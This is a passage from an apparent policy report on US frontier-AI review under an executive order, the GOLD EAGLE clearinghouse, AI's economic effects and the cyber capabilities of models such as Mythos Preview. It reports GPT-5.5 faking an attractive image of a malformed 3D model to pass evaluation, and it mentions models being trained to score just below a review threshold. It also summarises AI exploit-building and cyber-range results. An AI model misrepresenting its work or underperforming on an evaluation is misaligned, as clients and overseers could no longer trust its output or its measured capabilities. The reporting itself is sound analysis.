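When Trump signed the order, the government could already test unreleased models through CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. The institute argued that week that such agreements gave the administration what it needed without coercion.

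The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is consulted on setting up the system, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it on designation. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight called the FRONTIER Act, said AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The argument for the NSA is that its staff know more about breaking into computers than almost anyone else in government, but that gives them no special expertise in biology or in models that evade human control.

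### GOLD EAGLE

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. It comes from Section 2(d) of the order, and many reports have confused it with the review of models.

| | GOLD EAGLE | Model-review framework |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in the order | Section 2(d) | Section 3 |
| What companies provide | Reports of flaws in software | Access to unreleased AI models |
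| What officials do | Check and rank the flaws and coordinate repairs | Test hacking ability and help choose early users |
| Public status | Announced on 14 July 2026 | Complete by 1 August 2026, unpublished |

AI can now find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse collects reports generated with AI, sorts out the overlaps and decides which are most urgent. It then passes selected reports to VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University where the people who find flaws coordinate with the companies that must fix them before the flaws are made public. VINCE dates from 2020, and the team behind it has done this work since 1988.

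Participation is voluntary here too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can protect a company that reports a flaw from lawsuits and public-records requests, but only if the company meets the law's conditions. K&L Gates warned that a report sent through a university's platform might not qualify, and that the protections were due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

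The announcement by the White House (2026) covers scanning and repairs and does not mention reviewing models. Reporting a flaw to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse does not bring a company's own model under review. Four days after the announcement, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, mistakenly wrote on the technology site The Next Web that the government was controlling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through "the Gold Eagle programme". The mistake is understandable, because the clearinghouse uses frontier models in its work and another clause of Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

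### Who chooses the trusted partners

Officials had influenced access to Mythos before the order. About 50 organisations were using it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, when the White House rejected a plan to add roughly 70 more. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said that officials had security concerns and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. The list evidently grew anyway, since Breaking Defense reported 150 organisations in June.

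On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group at the administration's request. O'Brien wrote that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI, however, described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials had seen the list. It also said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

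CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding who received restricted models from both companies. According to Constantin's account of the story, the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, needed official approval. The White House responded that participation was voluntary. Both claims can be true, because a company can join a programme voluntarily and then have to accept the government's choice of customers.

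Documents from a later lawsuit support the core of CNBC's report. In October the government listed 28 messages, dated from 25 June to 17 September, in which it told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the date on the framework. The government also said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received, which suggests that companies proposed partners and officials cleared them. The descriptions of the messages do not show whether officials turned anyone down or how much the government changed the lists.

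Critics of different political leanings call this licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed, noting that OpenAI had accepted limits two weeks after the government used export controls on its chief rival. It accepted that those controls might have been legitimate, but worried that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and withhold it from the other, though it did not claim this had happened.

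Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that a mandatory licence would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim, and that courts would quickly block a licence without one. This matters less if companies comply before anyone goes to court. The order is voluntary, and under it OpenAI had a legal right to refuse the June request. But OpenAI had just seen that the government could stop a rival's release by other means, so "voluntary" is a poor description of its position that month.

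### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those present agreed to it. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not intend to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order requires the benchmark to be classified but neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework.

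Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The order, by contrast, mentions only cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between open and closed models. "National security risks" might include biological risks, for example, but Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined that phrase or "state-of-the-art".

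Nolan also reported that officials from several agencies would run the reviews, in high-security environments with detailed logs of access. Nolan suggested, based on a line from Axios that "employees would be limited from accessing models", that developers might have to restrict their own staff's access during a review. The line could equally refer to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders when officials hold a company's model.

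Excluding open-weight models makes practical sense because nobody can limit a model to trusted partners once its weights are public. It also exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary framework could not have compelled their developers to submit anything, but the NSA can test published weights without permission. American companies with open models disagreed about how the exclusion would affect them. Some saw fewer obstacles, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

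### Secrecy and the complaints about it

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train models on them, or train a model to score just below the threshold. The tasks might also reveal which weaknesses and methods of attack the agency knows about. Publishing a list of partners would show thieves where to look for access to a restricted model and show competitors who the developers' customers are.

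None of this explains why a small company cannot find out how to submit a model. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups from the left and right drew a similar distinction on 9 September, accepting that the government might withhold some portions of the framework but asking it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and could entrench the leaders' models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally left such developers out of its discussions.

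The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's account of the case, Allen (2026) objected that the administration had set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". A truly voluntary programme needs little authority, so the objection is weaker if companies can refuse to take part.

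The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, made up of the seven-page framework dated 31 July, a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, and the 28 messages about partners. The government cited the draft when asked for the programme's legal authority. It withheld the framework partly on national security grounds and warned that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage". Outsiders cannot judge that warning without the document, though a court can examine withheld records in private. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's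 grounds in the papers it reviewed, and the framework was still secret in early November.

As a remedy, Liu suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified, and would have grounds for complaint if it was rejected. The benchmark would stay classified, and officials would not have to name any partners.

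Allied governments have the same difficulty as the power company. The order does not limit trusted partners to Americans, but it does not mention foreign governments. In August, Axios could not establish whether any would qualify; the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments.

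## Why frontier capability matters to national economies

Governments want frontier models for growth as well as for security. The economic argument has four premises. The models can do work that people are now paid to do. That work adds noticeably to national output. The size of the gain depends on how capable the models are, as well as on how many firms use them. And some countries will gain much more than others. If all four are true, a government has good reason to care whether its companies can use the best models. Strong evidence now shows that models can do some paid work, but official statistics don't yet show much of a national gain from it.

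### Paid work on the Remote Labor Index

The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built mainly from real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers, collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each project includes a client's instructions, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, 29 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours.

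An AI agent gets the instructions and files for a project and produces its own version. Three human evaluators compare this with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers score agents only on 230 projects that they keep private so that developers cannot train on them.

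In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the time. The Center for AI Safety published much higher scores in mid-2026 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest scores are on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| When | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
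| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the increase in scores came from a better set-up. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing them $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. It had also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The scores therefore measure the model and its set-up together, but they are still a fair guide to what is available to firms, which can use the same methods.

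An AI with a 41% success rate would cut a client's costs by less than 41%, because the client pays for every attempt and has to hire a person whenever the AI fails. If each attempt costs $150, trying the AI first on a $200 project would cost about $267 on average, more than going straight to the freelancer. On a $633 project it would cost about $520, a saving of less than a fifth. Many attempts cost less than the $150 cap, and prices are falling, but the client also has to pay someone to check the work.

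Checking AI work is harder than it sounds. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D model, which was actually malformed. An automated judge or a busy client who didn't open the 3D file would have missed this.

The index also covers only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, and it excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, physical labour or results that take months to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the projects are well-defined and fairly self-contained. Much of a designer's job, for example, is working out what the client wants,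 but in these projects somebody has already written that down. Not every exclusion makes the models look better, though. Models are good at programming, but the index leaves out back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a web browser.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that AI's abilities mostly improve steadily across many tasks and seldom jump in a few. Steady progress can still produce a jump on a pass-or-fail test, which could explain an automation rate that more than doubled between two versions of Fable. If many projects are just short of what a client would accept, a modest improvement makes many of them acceptable at once.

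### From tasks to national output

The best-known low estimate of the national gain comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which the MIT economist first circulated in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that allows a simple multiplication when the changes are small:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

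Acemoglu calculated the 4.6% from two earlier studies. One estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, weighted by wages. The other, on computer vision, found that automation would pay for itself in only about 23% of the tasks the technology could do. He based the cost saving on early experiments in which AI assistants reduced labour costs by 27% on average. Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Acemoglu then lowered the result to 0.53%, because the tasks in the experiments were easier than those AI would be used for later.

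In a $30 trillion economy, a gain of 0.66% is worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. That is a large sum, but it adds only about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, too little to notice in the national accounts.

The multiplication is sound, but its inputs are out of date. The 27% comes from experiments with chat assistants from 2022 and 2023 that helped a person write or answer customers, whereas Fable 5.2 can finish some projects alone. If automation paid for itself in every task that AI could affect, the gain would rise to 2.9%. If the saving per task also doubled, the gain would be 5.7%. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research.

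Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adapted Acemoglu's method and got much larger estimates. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 points a year to American total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). Over ten years, that is roughly five to ten times Acemoglu's figure. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, they estimate the effect on labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Filippucci and colleagues explain in a policy brief that the range depends on how quickly firms adopt AI.

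Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts, and members of the public. Its working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

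| Estimate | What it measures | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | About 0.07 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues | US total factor productivity | 0.3 to 0.7 points |
| OECD, G7 study | Labour productivity in the most exposed G7 countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Forecasting survey, median | US GDP, compared with the usual medium-run forecast | About 0.5 points |
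| Forecasting survey, rapid AI progress | US GDP in 2050, compared with the survey's main forecast | 1.0 point |

In the survey's rapid scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms all software engineers, matches a highly competent chief executive at running companies, and controls robots that do most physical work faster than people. Economists gave this a 14% chance. They thought it would raise growth to 3.5%, which would make the American economy a quarter larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. They were very unsure, and their 80% range for growth in that year ran from 1% to 7%.

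Some researchers expect much faster growth that would keep accelerating as AI produces ideas and replaces labour. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between forecasts mainly to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence when most economists do not. The survey suggests another reason, since economists expected fairly ordinary growth even though they and AI experts gave almost the same probability, 61% and 62%, that AI progress would be at least moderate by 2030. The economists cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 5% when the survey closed, so the people who gave the 14% estimate may now consider it low.

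### What the American figures show

American productivity has been growing quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a revised annual growth rate of 4.9% for output per hour in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

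The timing is wrong for AI to explain most of the 0.8-point increase, even though its size fits the OECD's range. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's own effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strongest current models came out, but a model released in November could hardly have changed how firms worked in September.

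National figures are also too noisy to settle the argument between Acemoglu and the OECD this early. The bureau's first estimate of growth over the year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised one. That revision is more than four times the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted. The quarterly rate was revised even more, from the 3.6% reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) to 4.9%.

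Particular industries show better signs. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. An effect should appear here first because programmers took up AI early. But if a sector makes a twentieth of national output, its productivity growth has to rise by ten percentage points to add half a point to the national rate. Companies also increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity improvements to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though they have a motive to do so because investors like to hear it.

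AI investment, by contrast, is easy to see in the national accounts. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, business investment at 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Worldwide, corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

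GDP counts a new data centre when a company builds it, whether or not it ever proves useful, so this spending is not yet a gain from using AI. Much of the equipment comes from abroad. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so GDP does not change. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, noted that imports of chips and other AI goods held back growth in the quarter and data centres had displaced home building.

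GDP also misses some of the benefit, because people often value a free or cheap chatbot at much more than they pay for it. Stanford HAI estimated this difference at $172 billion a year for American users in early 2026, about half a percent of GDP. That is nearly as large as the whole gain Acemoglu expected after ten years, although the two figures measure different things.

### Better models or wider use

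A country could benefit from AI by having the best models or by using ordinary ones widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues for wide use. He says most of the gain from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, comes later, as ordinary firms across the economy learn to use them. In his view, the country that trains enough people to spread the technology pulls ahead, even if another country invented it. The more usual theory is that a great power rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits.

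Ding's evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time. The United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany partly because its many mechanical engineers spread new machine tools and methods through one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. But American firms used computers in many more industries, and Japan fell behind in productivity. These cases make the theory plausible but don't prove it, because there are only a few of them and each country differed from its rivals in many other ways.

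Acemoglu's multiplication also shows why wide use matters. Suppose one country has the best model, which cuts the cost of a task by 30%, but its firms use it for only 10% of tasks, so the country gains 3%. Another country has an older model that saves only 20%, but its firms use it for 25% of tasks, so it gains 5%. A country loses little by having a model some months behind the best if its firms need ten years to reorganise their work around AI.

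But the two factors are not independent. A better model makes more tasks worth handing over, and some work has value only if it is good enough to use. A client who rejects a poor floor plan, for example, gets no benefit from it. On the Remote Labor Index, the share of projects completed rose by 25 percentage points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, within about half a year. Customers seem to care about such differences. According to polling cited by Carollo and colleagues, fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI in March 2026 chose open models, although these are cheap or free.

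The main reply to Ding is that AI may speed up research and, unlike electricity, help to improve itself. If the leading country's models help it build the next generation sooner, its lead in AI, and in fields such as medicine or materials, could grow before other countries catch up. There is evidence that AI speeds up research. Carollo and colleagues think that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, and point to AI coding tools in AI laboratories, AlphaFold in protein research and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

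Whether faster research would lead to much faster growth depends on the slowest steps in the process. Suppose a drug project needs five months of analysis followed by five months of laboratory work. If AI did the analysis instantly, the project would take five months instead of ten, and a better model would save no more time unless the laboratory work also became faster. Economists call such steps weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several growth models with this feature, including one by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research. Growth in that model rises less than one might expect because tasks cannot easily replace one another, so those that still need people limit growth.

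Mathematics and software have few physical steps, so AI should speed them up most. AI research falls in between, because it is mostly software but needs experiments on scarce chips. A growing lead in AI itself is therefore the most plausible version of the reply. A growing lead across the economy is less likely, since research results also spread through publications, products and, for models, distillation. Ding's argument is therefore a good guide to the next few years for most countries. It is weaker for the two or three that might build frontier models, because a small lead could turn into a large one for them.

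### Who gains, and where the money goes

International organisations expect richer countries to gain more from AI. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. These figures include both jobs where AI could help workers and jobs where it could replace them. A later IMF paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), estimated that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warned that AI could reverse poorer countries' long progress in catching up.

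The gains also differ among rich countries. The OECD estimates the largest gains, of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, for economies that specialise in knowledge-intensive services and adopt AI quickly, such as the United States and Britain. Its estimates for several other G7 countries are up to 50% lower. The mix of industries can matter more than having a national frontier developer, since Britain is among the largest gainers without an independent one like France's Mistral.

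For developing countries, the bigger worry may be losing a route out of poverty. Many grew by moving workers from farms into factories and then into services for foreign customers, such as call centres. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, some respondents argued that AI would close off this route and that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The median expert thought that, with rapid AI progress, advanced economies would have a one-in-ten chance of growing by at least 10% in 2050, and emerging economies the same chance of growing by at least 11%. Emerging economies normally grow about two percentage points faster than advanced ones, so even in this very optimistic case they would catch up more slowly than they do now.

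All these estimates are about gains from using AI. A country can also earn money by selling AI, and the gains from use and the income from sales often go to different countries. If a Spanish insurer pays an American developer $1 million a year and saves $3 million in staff costs, Spain keeps the net gain of $2 million. The $1 million is an import for Spain and an export for the United States, where the developer pays most of its staff and, if it makes a profit, most of its tax. International rules generally let a country tax a company's profits only if the company has a real presence there, so Spain collects little or no tax on the developer's profits.

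If AI follows the pattern of past innovations, its users should get a much larger share of the value than its developers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. Competition has had a similar effect on AI so far. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, which is far more capable than the previous version, priced at $10. But only a few companies are at the frontier, so prices may not keep falling.

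The tax problem gets worse if AI replaces workers. In the Spanish example, the government used to collect income tax and social contributions on $3 million of wages. Now it can tax at most $2 million of extra profit, usually at a lower rate, and it may also have to pay unemployment benefits. If the former employees find other jobs, the country is better off. If they don't, a technology that raises national income can still leave the government short of money. Income can also shift substantially within a country. In the United States, workers' share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not attribute this to AI, and the share had been falling for years before ChatGPT was released.

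Hardware is a third source of income, including for countries with no frontier developer. Demand from data centres has driven up the price of memory chips, most of which come from South Korean and American companies. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors. These countries profit from the AI boom whether or not the models raise productivity, but they also depend on the boom continuing.

### Displaced workers

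Large job losses have not appeared in American statistics. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects overall, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the best-known study of young workers, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University, used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Technology companies also cut hiring in those years because interest rates had risen. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms, so interest rates are a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

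In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American business output rose by 2.6%, while hours worked rose by only 0.2%. AI replacing labour could explain the difference, but so could a fall in immigration and employers being unable to find staff. There are reports of such shortages in construction.

Forecasters expect more change if AI improves quickly. In the rapid scenario of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists predicted that the share of American adults in work or looking for it would drop from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last seen in 1939.

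Of six policies in the survey, economists liked retraining best, with 72% in favour. They thought it would keep about 2.8 million more Americans in the labour force in the rapid scenario. That would offset less than a third of the decline they expected by 2030, and they saw only a 10% chance that the government would adopt it.

### Dependence on AI investment

The investment boom has made the American economy more dependent on expectations about AI. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that AI largely drove both main sources of growth that quarter. Companies built data centres, and households spent more because their shares had gone up. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would cut investment and households would cut spending at the same time.

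The boom also has costs while it lasts. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment, which normally fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board found that AI had affected prices enough to raise headline inflation. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that data-centre investment pushes interest rates up, though weak housing investment was offsetting this in August. Higher rates make public debt more expensive, even in countries with no AI industry, because investors compare government bonds around the world. The size of the effect on rates is uncertain, and Baker doubts the common view that AI explains most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in the US government's ten-year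 borrowing rate.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. It thought shares in AI companies looked expensive and noted that a few large companies made up an unusually large part of the American stock market. In December 2025 the Bank turned to debt, citing industry figures which suggested that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as loans. A fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders, but if borrowers cannot repay, the losses spread to banks and other lenders.

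AI could still transform the economy after a market crash. British railway shares collapsed in the 1840s and internet shares in 2000, and both technologies went on to do so. Investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much or build too early. Finance ministries therefore face two partly separate risks. AI could disappoint and bring down the markets, or it could work well and displace workers. A country could also have a market crash first and the displacement afterwards.

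### Cyber risk to banks

Banks are attractive targets for hackers, and they depend on one another. Many use the same software and the same few cloud companies, so a single flaw can expose dozens of them. A bank that cannot make payments for a day leaves other banks short of money they expected, and frightened customers may withdraw their deposits. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found that nearly a fifth of reported cyber incidents were in the financial sector, and that the most extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion.

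Models that quickly find software flaws add to this risk. In April 2026, within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the threat, Bloomberg reported.

Banks with early access to such models can repair their systems first. Small banks are in a weaker position because they often rely on software suppliers to make repairs and have few security staff. Executive Order 14409 offers American community banks some help with access. Banks outside the United States use much of the same software, but the order does not entitle them to the same help.

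## Why frontier capability matters to national security

A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief. Security officials call such technology dual use because it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Export law uses the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can shape parts for airliners or missiles. Frontier models are dual use in both senses. The public evidence of danger is much better for hacking than for weapons or warfare, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and count how often it gets in.

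### How one skill serves attackers and defenders

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which made it better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic, which announced this version of Mythos in April 2026, did not train it specifically to hack. A developer cannot easily remove the ability to exploit flaws and keep the ability to repair them, because both depend on understanding how a program behaves when it receives input its programmers did not expect.

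An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it, while a defender only has to find the flaw and repair it. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits. In Anthropic's tests on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, its earlier model Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploit building, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

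The same review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), reaches a less certain conclusion about Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

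Defenders also gained. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real, so programmers waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this is probably where Mythos Preview helps defenders most.

Who benefits from a model that can find software flaws depends heavily on who has it first. Suppose a software company gets such a model on 1 April and takes until 31 May to repair a flaw that the model finds. A hospital then installs the repair on 30 June. Criminals who get a comparable model on 1 September would be too late to use that flaw against the hospital, but if they had also got one on 1 April, they would have had three months to attack. Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts organisations that install it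 late at greater risk.

Defenders can't count on a long head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that these gaps do not predict how soon open models will match the larger jump that came with Mythos Preview. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, still trailed the leading American models at hacking.

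Governments attack computer systems as well as defend them. The NSA spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones, and GCHQ does both for Britain. An agency that learns of a software flaw early can report it to the supplier or keep it secret and use it for spying. A foreign government therefore wants early access to a frontier model partly so that it can repair its own systems before another state's spies can use the model against them.

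### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In short challenges, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack requires moving through a network over many hours, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish.

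The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a small company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

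One frontier AI model failed Cooling Tower, a cyber range that simulates the control of industrial equipment. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the range.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
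| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would be able to handle tasks of just under three hours after a year at the older rate, and nearly six hours at the newer one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete longer tasks than either trend predicted.

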